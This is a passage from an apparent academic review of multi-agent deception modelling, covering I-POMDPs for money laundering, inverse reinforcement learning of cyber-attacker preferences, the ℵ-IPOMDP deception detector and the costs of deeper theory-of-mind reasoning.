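Even a modest I-POMDP can take too long to solve. *Towards Applying Interactive POMDPs to Real-World Adversary Modeling* (Ng, Meyers and colleagues, 2010) uses the framework to model money launderers who try to move dirty money through accounts, companies and casinos until it looks clean. Law enforcement places sensors to find the money and tries to confiscate it.

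In the original design, each side could spread its assets over several places, which made the number of possible states grow exponentially, so existing algorithms could not solve the model. Ng and colleagues reduced it to a single sum of money in one of 11 places and a sensor in one of eight places or none, which makes 99 joint states. They used their own best guesses for the probabilities. By their measure, which also counts actions and observations, the reduced problem was still almost 20 times as large as any previously solved as an I-POMDP.

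The program approximated each agent's beliefs with a limited number of samples. With five samples, planning two steps ahead took 31 seconds, three steps about 16 minutes and four steps 4.6 hours. Planning five steps ahead did not finish within the 24-hour limit. With 50 samples, even planning four steps ahead did not finish within that limit.

In 50 simulated games with equal settings, the launderers did better on average. Giving law enforcement more samples or a broader view of possible observations made no noticeable difference. Law enforcement gained the advantage only when each side assumed the other planned just one step ahead. It then began to confiscate money, whereas in the other experiments it kept placing its sensor in the same spot.

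Ng and colleagues' experiments do not show that underestimating an opponent is a good strategy. Law enforcement's sampled beliefs were almost completely certain in every experiment except the one it won, so the sampling approximation may have caused the earlier failures. The experiments also varied how far each side looked ahead, not how many layers of belief it represented.

In the model, law enforcement knows from the start that its opponent is laundering money and only has to work out where the money is, so it does not test whether a defender can recognise intent. Ng and colleagues argue that the model captures interactions that anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour without modelling the culprit, cannot. They did not compare how well the two methods perform.

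### Inferring preferences without nested beliefs

A defender can learn something about an attacker's motives without modelling the attacker's beliefs. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a computer's activity logs. They link related events into a sequence of actions, such as gaining access or deleting evidence. They then use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer preferences that would explain those actions.

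The attacker's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is a weighted sum of six features:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*₆*φ*₆(*s*, *a*)

Each *φ* indicates whether a feature is present, and each weight *w* indicates how much the attacker values it. The six features are leaving evidence, being identifiable, using sophisticated methods, having a severe impact, erasing evidence and staying for a long time. The honeypot defender chose from a list of intents that its designers fixed in advance. The newer method doesn't need such a list, but it can only find preferences that combine these six features.

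Shinde and Doshi tested the method on six attacks that security specialists had carried out for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each attack contained between 7 and 55 actions. In five of them, the method's highest-ranked features were exactly the ones Shinde and Doshi had assigned as ground truth. In the sixth, the highest-ranked features also included one that was not in the ground truth, the erasing of evidence.

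This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Shinde and Doshi based the ground truth on accounts of what the attackers did, not on what the attackers said they wanted. They note that true preferences are usually unavailable, so they also compared the rankings from two versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 and were statistically significant in five of the six attacks. But both versions used the same actions and features, so they could share the same mistakes.

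The results give some reason to doubt that the method identifies what attackers intend. In all six attacks, being identifiable and leaving evidence were among the attacker's strongest apparent preferences. Few attackers want to be caught, so they more likely could not carry out their attacks without leaving traces. When attackers failed to erase their files, the method also inferred that they placed little value on erasing evidence, although they may have been unable to erase it.

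Leaving out beliefs creates a similar ambiguity. If an attacker leaves early because it suspects a honeypot, the method cannot represent that suspicion and may infer that the attacker prefers short attacks. The honeypot defender could consider both explanations.

Shinde and Doshi hope that preferences will help investigators identify attackers, because preferences change less than tools do. This might not work if attackers knew about the method, because a group could leave traces that suggest another group's habits, and investigators using the method would mistake these for the group's real preferences. None of the six features represents a wish to mislead the investigator.

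Some preferences are easier to fake than others. Evidence of skill should be harder to fake than evidence of its absence, because a skilled attacker can use crude methods more easily than an unskilled one can use sophisticated methods. To use this difference, an investigator would have to consider what the attacker expects investigators to infer. This requires DoM(2), one level above an attacker that plants a false trail at DoM(1).

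### What a field test would need

None of these studies measures how well a defender can tell attackers from harmless users. Geib and Goldman's library contains only hackers' goals. Legitimate users have no reason to visit a honeypot, and Shinde and Doshi analyse attacks that investigators have already discovered. A method that reliably separates thieves from vandals could still flag many harmless users on an ordinary network.

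Testing this would require records from both groups and reliable information about what each person intended. Shinde and colleagues planned to move their honeypot outside their institution's firewall, which would expose it to real attackers but would not reveal what those attackers wanted. Specialists who attack a system with permission can be told which goal to pursue, so their intent is known. Intent is also known in simulations. In *Simulating and classifying behavior in adversarial environments based on action-state traces*, Borrajo, Veloso and Shah (2020) simulate money laundering, where criminals change their strategies to evade the authorities. But a simulated criminal can use only the strategies its program can generate.

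The attackers would also need time to learn how the defender works and an incentive to mislead it. The programmed attackers in the honeypot followed fixed policies. Shinde and colleagues mention a further test with human attackers but leave the details to a supplement.

Finally, the defenders should differ only in their depth of mentalising, with the same decoys, information and computing time. Some of their opponents should reason more deeply than they do, since the defender always reasoned more deeply than its opponent in Shinde and colleagues' main experiments.

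## Can a shallow agent notice deception that it cannot explain?

A defender that cannot follow an attacker's reasoning may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues give the example of a trickster who buys a drink with a coin on a rod and then pulls the coin out of the machine. A vending machine that compared the number of coins in its box with the number of cans it had released would detect the theft, even though it has no concept of rods or tricksters.

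Their *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) gives a shallow agent a similar safeguard. The agent keeps the same depth of mentalising and the same model set but gains two procedures. The *ℵ-mechanism* checks whether the opponent's behaviour fits any type in the model set, and the *ℵ-policy* sets what the agent does if none fits.

An agent cannot use Bayes' rule to notice deception that it cannot explain, because the rule only compares types with each other. The ℵ-mechanism tests each type separately, so all of them can fail.

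### Two checks for each type

After every round, the receiver takes each type in its model set and simulates 200 sequences of offers that a sender of that type might have made so far. It then compares the real offers with the simulated ones in two ways.

The typicality check measures repetition. The receiver compresses every sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. The type passes if

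*q*(*δ*) ≤ compression ratio of the real offers ≤ *q*(1 − *δ*)

where *q*(*δ*) is the value that a share *δ* of the simulated ratios fall below. With *δ* = 0.1, the real ratio must lie within the middle 80 percent of the simulated ones.

The reward check works the same way with money. The receiver calculates how much it would have earned in simulated games against that type, and the type passes if

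*q*(*ω*) ≤ total reward so far ≤ *q*(1 − *ω*)

If a type fails either check in any round, the receiver excludes it for the rest of the game, since the framework assumes that opponents don't change type. When no type is left, the receiver concludes that its opponent is outside its model set.

The checks catch different mistakes. A sender that poses as random but always offers 0.2 reveals itself by repeating the same offer. If it varied its offers between 0 and 0.3, compression would reveal less, because compression depends on how often offers repeat and hardly at all on their size. The receiver's low total would still expose the sender.

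Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver has to depart from its disguise at some point. If it behaved exactly like the type it imitates, the receiver would already be making the best response to it, and the deceiver would gain nothing. Their method of detecting this departure comes from computer security, where Evans and colleagues (2007) used compression to identify intruders posing as legitimate users. The ℵ-mechanism needs only a model of the behaviour the agent expects, whereas many behaviour-based security systems need labelled examples of malicious behaviour.

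### What the reward check costs a deceiver

The deceiver in the earlier worked example opened with 0.5 and then offered 0.2 in every round. Suppose the receiver accepts every offer, uses the reward check with *ω* = 0.1, and knows the exact percentiles. The opening offer rules out an undisguised greedy sender, because a first offer above 0.2 is outside the range for that type. After three offers, the deceiver has given 0.9, which is above the minimum of 0.8 for a random sender. After four, it has given 1.1, but the minimum has risen to 1.2. This rules out a random sender too, so the receiver has no types left.

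A deceiver that wants to pass for random through all twelve rounds has to give more. The table shows the smallest totals that satisfy the reward check at the end of the game. These figures are approximate and do not come from the simulations. The sender's surplus is what it keeps beyond its own minimum share.

| Reward check | Total given to the receiver | Surplus, threshold 0.1 | Surplus, threshold 0.5 |
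|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.5, then 0.2 each round) | 2.7 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| *ω* = 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| *ω* = 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

Keeping up the disguise is still very profitable for a sender with a threshold of 0.1, but a sender with a threshold of 0.5 has much less reason to do it. With *ω* = 0.3, the second sender could offer 0.3 and then nothing, earning a surplus of 0.7 in two rounds, which is more than it would get from twelve rounds of satisfying the check.

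### Refusal as a threat

As long as at least one opponent type still passes the checks, the receiver acts on its Bayesian beliefs. The checks don't correct those beliefs, so the receiver may go on acting as if it faced a type that has already failed. Once every type has failed, it ignores its beliefs about the opponent and follows what Alon and colleagues call an out-of-belief policy.

In a zero-sum game, this policy is *minimax*, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax assumes that the opponent wants to do as much harm as possible. This assumption is too pessimistic for the ultimatum game, where both players gain from an accepted offer, so the receiver instead uses a *grim trigger* and refuses every later offer.

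Refusal hurts the receiver too, since even a poor offer is worth more than nothing. It can still leave the receiver better off, because a DoM(1) sender simulates the receiver before making an offer. The simulation that lets the sender exploit the receiver also lets it foresee which offer would rule out the last sender type the receiver still considers possible, after which the sender would earn nothing. The sender may therefore prefer to offer more, even if the receiver doesn't understand the sender at all.

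A deceiver that did not foresee the refusal would trigger it. In the worked example, the receiver would stop accepting after the fourth offer and end the game with 1.1, instead of the 2.7 it would have collected without the defence. The sender would get 2.9 instead of 9.3, but that loss helps the receiver only if it makes senders behave better. The simulations give the threat its best chance of doing so, because the sender knows exactly how the mechanism works.

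The threat also weakens as the game nears its end. In the last round, a sender has no later rewards to lose, so it can offer nothing without penalty. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the framework should do more to guard against last-minute betrayal. They also note that a grim trigger punishes an accidental bad offer as harshly as a deliberate one. If the players could communicate, a warning might be enough.

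### How much the defence helped

Alon and colleagues reran the ultimatum game with the same two DoM(1) senders and a DoM(0) receiver that had the defence. Both senders still posed as random, but they could no longer make only low offers or repeat the same offer so often. With *δ* = 0.1 and *ω* = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. With both parameters at 0.3, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 triggered the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio was again lower than without the defence.

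The ratio can fall even when refusals reduce both players' rewards, so the receiver's own earnings are a better measure of whether it benefited. Alon and colleagues measured these earnings for 25 combinations of *δ* and *ω*, and compared them with the 0.1 per round that a deceived receiver gets without the defence.

| Sender | Receiver's average per round without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
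| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 at most settings, about 0.2 at the best |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Less than 0.1 unless *δ* and *ω* are both 0.1 |
| Truly random | About 0.5 | About 0.4 at low settings, less at high ones |

In the best result, the receiver's reward doubled but was still only a fifth of the money. Some settings more than halved its reward against the deceiver with the lower threshold. The deceiver with the higher threshold usually set off the alarm quickly, as expected from the surplus calculation, and both players lost. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because deception is no longer profitable, but a receiver that cannot choose another partner loses money too.

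The paper gives the number of simulations per combination as 50 in the main text but 20 in the caption for the receiver's rewards, so the precision of the averages is uncertain.

The paper is also inconsistent about *ω*. One passage says that a small *ω* narrows the range of acceptable rewards, but in the algorithm a small *ω* widens it. A value of 0.1 accepts the middle 80 percent of simulated totals, while 0.3 accepts only the middle 40 percent. The discussion of false alarms and the calculations here are consistent with the algorithm. The caption that reports the doubled reward attributes it to a small *ω* and a tight reward range, which cannot both be right under the algorithm's definition, so it is unclear whether the best setting was strict or lenient about reward.

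The evidence on which check matters more is mixed. Overall, the reward check was more likely to fail first, although the typicality check tended to act in earlier rounds. For the illustrated game with *δ* = 0.1 and *ω* = 0.3, Alon and colleagues attributed the alarm to too many repeated offers in the 2024 version, but to low rewards in the published paper.

### False alarms

The defence often flags a truly random sender as an impostor. With *δ* and *ω* both at 0.1, the false alarm rate stayed below 50 percent, but at high settings it approached 100 percent. Alon and colleagues themselves call the mechanism "overly aggressive".

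Much of this follows from how the checks work. By definition, about 20 percent of random senders fall outside the reward range in any given round when *ω* is 0.1, and about 60 percent do when it is 0.3. The receiver repeats this check for twelve rounds, adds a second check, and never readmits a type that has failed, so an honest sender who fails by chance in any round cannot recover.

A false alarm is especially wasteful against a random sender, because the receiver gives up about half a unit per round and influences nobody.

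Better tuning can only partly solve the problem. A designer can simulate the types in the model set to find out how often the checks would wrongly reject them, but can't use those simulations to find out how many deceivers would pass them, because the deceiver is not in the model set. Alon and colleagues found that the best settings against one deceiver were not the best against the other, or against a random sender.

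Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common deceivers are. At low settings, it lowers the receiver's reward by about 0.1 per round against a random sender. At the best settings, it raises the reward by about 0.1 per round against the deceiver with a threshold of 0.1. Even if a single setting had both effects, the receiver would benefit overall only if it met such deceivers more often than random senders. This estimate leaves out plain self-interested senders, for which the paper does not report false alarms.

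Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive detector of this kind could also produce paranoid-like behaviour in people, without the over-mentalising that their earlier work proposed as a cause.

### Self-protection in the zero-sum game

Minimax reduces the loss from an alarm. In the game with two payoff tables, a DoM(2) column player can exploit a DoM(1) row player's bluff. Alon and colleagues gave the row player the ℵ-mechanism, so in this game it protects an agent that set out to deceive.

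The reward check is no use in this game because the players don't see their payoffs until the end. The typicality check can be simpler than in the ultimatum game, since the row player expects its opponent to choose the same column almost every time. It compares how often each action occurs with how often it should:

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ *δ* × expected frequency

Frequencies vary a lot by chance in the first few rounds, so Alon and colleagues adjust *δ* as the game goes on.

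When the column player keeps choosing the right-hand column, its behaviour stops fitting any DoM(0) type, and the row player switches to minimax. If the true table is *G*₁, the row player's worst outcome is 0 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, so it plays top, as an honest player would. The column player can then do no better than the middle column, and both players score 0.

The row player gets this result without understanding or punishing its opponent. But it knows which table is in use, an advantage that many victims of deception lack. A column player that doesn't know the table could lose up to 4 points by choosing left or middle, and up to 2 by choosing right. If it chose the column whose worst loss is smallest, it would always play right, and an informed row player could take 2 points from it every round. That is better than losing 4 to the bluff, but worse than the 0 it could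 secure if it knew the table.

### Irritation in the trust game

Alon and colleagues developed their framework from the model of irritation in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018). The model describes how people play a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back.

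In the model, each player has an irritability *ζ* between 0 and 1 and starts the game calm. Whenever the partner sends less than the player expected, the player's irritation rises by *ζ*, up to a maximum of 1. When the partner sends more than expected, it falls by the same amount. Irritation *v* sets how often the player follows an irritated policy instead of its usual one:

P(action) = (1 − *v*) × P(action | calm) + *v* × P(action | irritated)

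An irritated player stops planning ahead, cares only about its own money and ignores everything it has learned about its partner. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange*, which uses the same model, describes this as a drop to theory-of-mind level −1, equivalent to DoM(−1). Like the ℵ-mechanism, irritation responds to a gap between what an agent expected and what it got, and the agent then acts without a model of its opponent's mind.

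Two simulations by Hula and colleagues show how the outcome depends on whether the partner foresees this. In both, the trustee makes a poor repayment in the second round, which raises the investor's irritation to 0.5. In the first simulation, the trustee knows that investors can become irritated. After the investor retaliates, the trustee raises its estimate that the investor is irritable to 58 percent, makes a generous repayment and avoids further trouble until near the end of the game. In the second simulation, neither player considers that its partner might be irritable. The trustee misses its chance to make amends, and the investor's irritation reaches 1. Investments stay low for the rest of the game, and both players earn much less than they could have.

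Irritation also helps explain how real people play. Hula and colleagues fitted the model to games between 93 pairs of people. In one game, the investor sent nothing in rounds 4 and 7, each time after a poor repayment. Without irritation or risk aversion, the model predicted this in 11 percent of simulations for round 4 and 13.5 percent for round 7, and adding both raised the figures to 43 and 53 percent. The full model predicted 43 percent of investors' choices, compared with 20 percent by chance, and 47 percent of trustees' choices.

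The study included 55 trustees with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves sudden ruptures in trust, and 38 healthy trustees. According to the fitted model, 60 percent of the trustees with the disorder and 29 percent of the healthy trustees felt no guilt about taking more than their partner, did not expect their partner to become irritated, or both. Hula and colleagues defined this category after seeing the data and planned to test it on new participants. They also acknowledge that the model uses seven parameters to explain only ten choices per person.

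These results support the idea that people react when a partner disappoints them. They don't show that people can detect hidden deception this way, because a trustee who keeps the money does so openly.

Irritation is easier to reverse than the ℵ-policy. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, another trust-game study, models irritation as the same gradual shift, which a better repayment can reverse. Under the ℵ-policy, an agent in the ultimatum game switches permanently from full cooperation to none. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the policy's yes-or-no test with a measure of how well each type fits, which could make the response less severe.

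### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the opponent has failed the checks for every type in the model set, but not why. Alon and colleagues assume that the only reason is a difference in depth, but a real agent could have the wrong expectations for many other reasons. For example, the observer on the grid who didn't know about the shop could be surprised by a walker who wasn't trying to deceive anyone. An opponent who makes more random choices than the agent expects can also set off an alarm by accident, but allowing for more randomness makes a deceiver harder to detect.

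Even unexpected generosity can trigger the alarm, because the reward range has an upper limit. In the calculation above with *ω* = 0.1, a sender that gave more than about 7.4 units in twelve rounds would no longer pass as random. The receiver might then start to refuse generous offers. A designer could remove the upper limit, but a sender may also use generosity as bait. Alon and colleagues mention the witch in "Hansel and Gretel", who is kind to the children until she has them in her power.

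An opponent that reasons less deeply than expected can also set off the alarm. In the strict hierarchy, a DoM(−1) opponent may match none of the opponent types a DoM(1) agent considers, even though the agent could easily understand it. Alon and colleagues suggest including all lower levels in the model set. Without them, the agent may threaten an opponent that cannot foresee the threat and so cannot respond in advance.

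A DoM(1) sender can avoid setting off the alarm by calculating how much the limits allow it to take and taking exactly that much. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. The limits still cap what the sender can take, as long as the harm shows up in the receiver's rewards as the game goes on. They offer little protection against an opponent that behaves perfectly until it can do all its damage in a single move.

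An agent could learn more by testing its opponent, as the honeypot defender did with its decoys. Alon and colleagues note that security systems need to probe users to confirm who they are, which the ℵ-mechanism does not do. They also suggest applying similar checks to the output of language models, to catch people who use them to manipulate others, but have not tested this. These checks would require a reliable account of what normal output looks like in each context.

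An alarm could also prompt an agent to reason more deeply instead of abandoning its beliefs. Alon and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Yu and colleagues in which agents learn from experience how to respond to opponents that reason more deeply than they do. The method cannot detect when an agent faces such an opponent, so an alarm could signal when to start learning. But an opponent that knew about the learning could manipulate it, and Alon and colleagues warn that adding depth on both sides could become a resource-intensive arms race.

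## How much depth is enough, and what does too much cost?

In the games of Alon and colleagues, an agent can detect a deceiver if it reasons one level more deeply than the deceiver does. Outside those games, an agent seldom knows how deeply a deceiver reasons. It can't safely just reason as deeply as possible, because the gains shrink after the first few levels while the computation keeps growing. An agent that reasons deeply can also mistake unstrategic behaviour for strategy.

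### What an extra level is worth

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured the value of depth by pitting simulated agents against opponents one level shallower. They count orders as psychologists do, so their order *k* is roughly DoM(*k*−1). One of their games was rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players have just played rock:

| Depth | Prediction about the opponent | Reply |
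|---|---|---|
| DoM(−1) | She will play rock again | Paper |
| DoM(0) | She expects rock from me, so she will play paper | Scissors |
| DoM(1) | She thinks I expect rock and will play paper, so she will play scissors | Rock |
| DoM(2) | She thinks I will play scissors, so she will play rock | Paper |

With only three moves, the DoM(2) agent ends up with the same reply as the DoM(−1) agent. Extra depth might therefore look useless just because the game is small. To check this, de Weerd and colleagues added a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other. In a third version, each of the five moves loses to two others, which makes players harder to predict. The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens, worth 1 to 5, and bids one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and neither player can use a token twice.

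Each pair played 20 games in a row, or 50 in Limited Bidding. The researchers varied how much weight each agent gave to the latest move, on a scale from 0 (it never learns) to 1 (it remembers only the last move).

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a DoM(0) agent beat a DoM(−1) opponent on average whenever its learning speed was above 0.1. A DoM(1) agent did almost as well against a DoM(0) opponent. A DoM(2) agent won by a much smaller margin, and lost on average if it learned quickly and its opponent learned slowly. Between DoM(3) and DoM(2), the faster learner usually won.

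The five-move game gave much the same result, so the number of moves doesn't explain it. When each move had two winning replies, even the DoM(1) agent needed a learning speed above 0.7 to come out ahead reliably. In Limited Bidding, where scores run from −1 to 1, the DoM(2) agent averaged more than 0.1 only against an opponent that didn't learn at all, and the DoM(3) agent had no advantage.

These agents always chose the move that looked best, which makes them easy to predict. An earlier study of the three rock-paper-scissors games, *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors* by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, found the same pattern in agents that chose each move in proportion to its chance of winning.

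The DoM(2) agent gains little because its DoM(1) opponent changes strategy so often that she is hard to exploit. Both agents start by playing like DoM(−1) agents and move to higher levels as their predictions at those levels succeed. When the DoM(2) agent begins to play at DoM(1), all of the opponent's predictions fail, so she loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a DoM(−1) agent. If the DoM(2) agent adapts, the opponent can predict it again and moves back up.

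DoM(2) is also the depth the receiver in the ultimatum game needs to recognise feigned randomness. The small gains in these games don't show that this depth is of little use. The opponents in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations could abandon a model that had stopped working, whereas the deceived receiver kept its model for all twelve rounds. They could also break even on average in all four games by moving at random, without understanding anyone. And no agent in these games had a harmless type to imitate, so the scores measure how well agents predict moves, not how well they recognise a hidden intention.

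Deeper mentalising also takes resources that an agent could use for other things, such as memory. In further experiments, de Weerd and colleagues found that in rock-paper-scissors an agent seemed to benefit more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from modelling her mind. In Limited Bidding, however, modelling her mind had benefits that memory alone did not provide.

### How deeply people reason

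People can use at least DoM(1) when a game calls for it. In the marble game, senders fitted their lies to what receivers would believe. De Weerd and colleagues describe another game, in which participants look for an object that someone has hidden in one of four boxes, three marked A and one marked B. Participants tend to ignore the B box, apparently because they think the hider would expect a seeker to look there first. Someone who disliked the odd box out would make the same choice, so this is indirect evidence of nested beliefs.

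In *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) estimated players' depth of mentalising from how they played a ten-round trust game between an investor and a trustee. Their model describes each player by depth of mentalising, level of guilt about ending up with more than the partner, and *planning horizon*, the number of rounds the player looks ahead. They number depth the same way as Alon and colleagues.

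The model can distinguish only two depths for each role. A DoM(0) trustee thinks its actions won't change the investor's behaviour, so it has no reason to plan and acts just like a DoM(−1) trustee. A DoM(1) investor, who expects a DoM(0) trustee, then makes the same predictions as a DoM(0) investor. Hula and colleagues therefore compared investors at DoM(0) and DoM(2) and trustees at DoM(0) and DoM(1).

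In one set of simulations, a DoM(1) trustee with a moderate sense of guilt first returned more than a fair share to attract larger investments, and later kept more for itself. A DoM(0) investor believed until close to the end that its partner was guilt-ridden and would share fairly. A DoM(2) investor remained unsure and began reducing its investments soon after the trustee turned greedy.

In these simulations, both players looked seven rounds ahead. When the DoM(2) investor looked only two rounds ahead, the same trustee exploited it for almost the entire game. A trustee that looked only two rounds ahead turned greedy before it had built up much trust. The trust game simulations, unlike those of the ultimatum game, varied depth and planning separately, and the investor needed both in order to protect itself. An agent that uses its computing time to model another level of belief, and plans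 less far ahead as a result, may become easier to deceive.

Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to games that earlier researchers had recorded, played by 195 pairs of people (though the sizes of the four groups add up to 193). The investors were all healthy, and the groups differed in who the trustee was. Judging by the reported likelihoods, the model gave a typical choice a probability of about 31 percent, compared with 20 percent by chance.

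Investors with an anonymous trustee seemed to reason more deeply than those in most of the other groups, including people who had briefly met their trustee before the game. Hula and colleagues suggest that after such a meeting, people may think less about possible deception. If so, a brief meeting beforehand could help a deceiver by making the target reason less deeply. But each group had different people in it, and the researchers did not test this explanation directly. In their model, players try to work out how guilty a partner feels but not how deeply the partner reasons, so it can't capture an investor who adjusts their own depth to match.

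### How many opponents reason more deeply?

A *cognitive hierarchy* describes a population as a mixture of people who reason at different levels. In the version that Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, level-0 players don't reason strategically, and players at every other level assume that everyone else is at some lower level. The number of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution:

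P(level *k*) = *e*^(−*τ*) *τ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *τ* is the average level. Hula and colleagues give about 1.5 as an example of the low averages that researchers find in many games. Level *k* corresponds roughly to DoM(*k*−1), so the average person would be somewhere between DoM(0) and DoM(1). With *τ* = 1.5, an agent that met people at random would face the following mix:

| Agent's own level | Opponents at that level or deeper | Opponents exactly one level below | Opponents further below |
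|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or DoM(0) | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 2, or DoM(1) | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 3, or DoM(2) | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| 4, or DoM(3) | 7% | 13% | 81% |

An agent cannot model opponents who reason at least as deeply as it does. The share of such opponents falls quickly, from 78 percent for an agent at level 1 to 19 percent for one at level 3. Each added level therefore helps an agent that can model every lower level, but by less each time.

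The strict hierarchy that Alon and colleagues use leads to a different conclusion, because each agent models only the level directly below its own. Such an agent models at most a third of its opponents correctly, and it reaches that share at level 2. At level 4, it would overestimate the sophistication of 81 percent of the people it met.

These figures are only an illustration, because the average comes from games that did not measure deception. People who set out to deceive have probably thought about their target's beliefs, so they may reason more deeply than a random sample of players. A defender who faces mostly such people would need more depth than the table suggests.

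### The cost of computation

Better algorithms can make some extra reasoning feasible, but there are limits to how much computation they can save. The method that Hula and colleagues developed was 200 times as fast as an earlier one when both planned two rounds ahead, which let them study players who plan seven rounds ahead.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) examines these limits for *epistemic planning*, the problem of finding actions that lead from one state of knowledge to another. The goal might be for one colleague to learn something without another finding out. If knowledge can nest without limit, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. The paper's planner therefore ignores knowledge that is more than *b* layers deep. A bound of *b* corresponds roughly to DoM(*b*−1).

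A puzzle from their paper helps show what a bound excludes. Anne and Bob each get a number from 0 to 5, and both know the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 3 and Bob has 4.

1. Anne thinks that Bob might have 2.
2. If Bob had 2, he would think that Anne might have 1.
3. If Anne had 1, she would think that Bob might have 0.

Someone now truthfully announces that Bob doesn't know Anne's number. This rules out the last possibility, because if Bob had 0, he would know that Anne has 1. The announcement changes beliefs only at the third level, in what Anne thinks Bob might think she considers possible. A planner with a bound of 2 would treat the announcement as if it had no effect.

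Within its bound, the planner is reliable. Bolander and colleagues prove that every plan it returns works, and that it finds a plan whenever one exists that requires no more than *b* layers. They also show how large a bound is always sufficient for a plan of up to *u* actions:

*b* = *c* × *u* + *o*

where *o* is the number of layers in the goal and *c* is the largest number of layers in any action's conditions or effects. For example, if the goal is for Anne to know a fact (*o* = 1) and each action depends on what one person knows (*c* = 1), a bound of 5 is enough for every plan of four actions.

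The cost of raising the bound is extreme in the worst case. Each layer adds another exponential to the number of situations that the planner may have to tell apart. With *p* yes-or-no facts and *a* agents, that number is at most

*N*₀ = 2^*p*, and *N*ᵦ = 2^(*p* + *a* × *N*ᵦ₋₁)

where the subscript is the bound. For two agents and a single fact, this allows 2 situations at a bound of 0, 32 at a bound of 1, and about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ at a bound of 2.

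A planner can avoid much of this computation by starting at a shallow depth. Bolander and colleagues' program begins with the number of layers in the goal and adds one only if it finds no plan. They tested it on a problem in which an agent has to turn on a row of switches, each watched by a different supervisor. Each added switch complicates what the supervisors know about each other, but that knowledge is irrelevant to the goal. With eight switches, the program found a plan in 16 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for a planner without a depth limit. With nine, it took 3 minutes, while the other planner had not finished after 30 minutes.

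None of these problems involves an adversary, so any lesson for dealing with deceivers is an inference. A failed search signals that the planner needs to go deeper. The receiver in the ultimatum game gets no such signal, because it always finds a policy that looks best against a random sender. Plans are also guaranteed to work only if the description of what everyone knows at the start is correct, and a deceiver would try to falsify that description.

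### Malice where there is none

A deep reasoner can also fail against a simple opponent. Alon and colleagues showed this in their 2024 version of the ultimatum game by giving the receiver a depth of DoM(2). This depth helps against the DoM(1) sender that poses as random, because the receiver recognises the disguise and pretends in turn. Even if it would accept any amount, it refuses low offers as a more demanding receiver would, which pushes the less generous of the two senders to offer more.

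The same receiver becomes suspicious of a sender that really is random. It knows that a DoM(1) sender would try to look random, so it needs more evidence before it accepts that a sender is random. It took five rounds on average to accept this, compared with two for a DoM(0) receiver. Alon and colleagues report that the delay had only a limited effect on the receiver's reward.

The DoM(2) receiver lost more against the plain self-interested senders, which a DoM(0) receiver handles easily. Its model set doesn't include these senders, and a DoM(1) sender trying to look random would not open with such low offers, so it concludes that the offers are random and accepts them. Because the receiver never refuses, the sender never improves its offers, and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

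In simulations by Alon and colleagues, an overly strategic receiver loses money mostly because its partner's open greed is too simple for it to recognise. The receiver also falsely believes that its partner is trying to trick it, but this accounts for less of the loss than their summary suggests. An agent can therefore miss an exploitative intention by reasoning too deeply or not deeply enough.

The strict hierarchy is largely responsible. Suppose the receiver also considered plain self-interested senders, but gave them a probability of only 1 percent and random senders 99 percent. A plain sender almost always offers nothing at first, and continues to if the receiver accepts. A random sender offers nothing one time in eleven. After three such offers, the receiver would be 93 percent sure that the sender was self-interested, and could start to refuse, as a DoM(0) receiver does. However, including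 the lower levels would not stop the receiver from suspecting truly random senders, because their offers can look like a deceiver's.

Suspicion also depends on whether the receiver thinks actions reveal intentions. When Alon and colleagues made the senders' choices much noisier, the DoM(2) receiver still mistook a random sender for a DoM(1) sender, but it now attributed the odd offers to noise from a benign partner rather than to a trick.

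The paper proposes over-mentalising as a possible cause of paranoia. Some earlier research suggests a deficit in mentalising instead, since people who are worse at attributing mental states to characters in short stories are more likely to have psychosis. Other studies found that people with high paranoia are slow to revise their beliefs about a partner. The simulated receiver is similarly hard to correct, even though it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because its own behaviour prevents the relevant evidence from appearing. This makes the proposal plausible, but the simulations did not include any patients. An oversensitive anomaly detector could produce similar suspicion, so we could not identify the mechanism from paranoid behaviour alone.

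### When to reason more deeply

If both too little and too much depth are costly, an agent could adjust its depth to its opponent. Whether another level is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to need it and on what is at stake. As a rough rule, an agent should go deeper if

*d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *d*) × *e*

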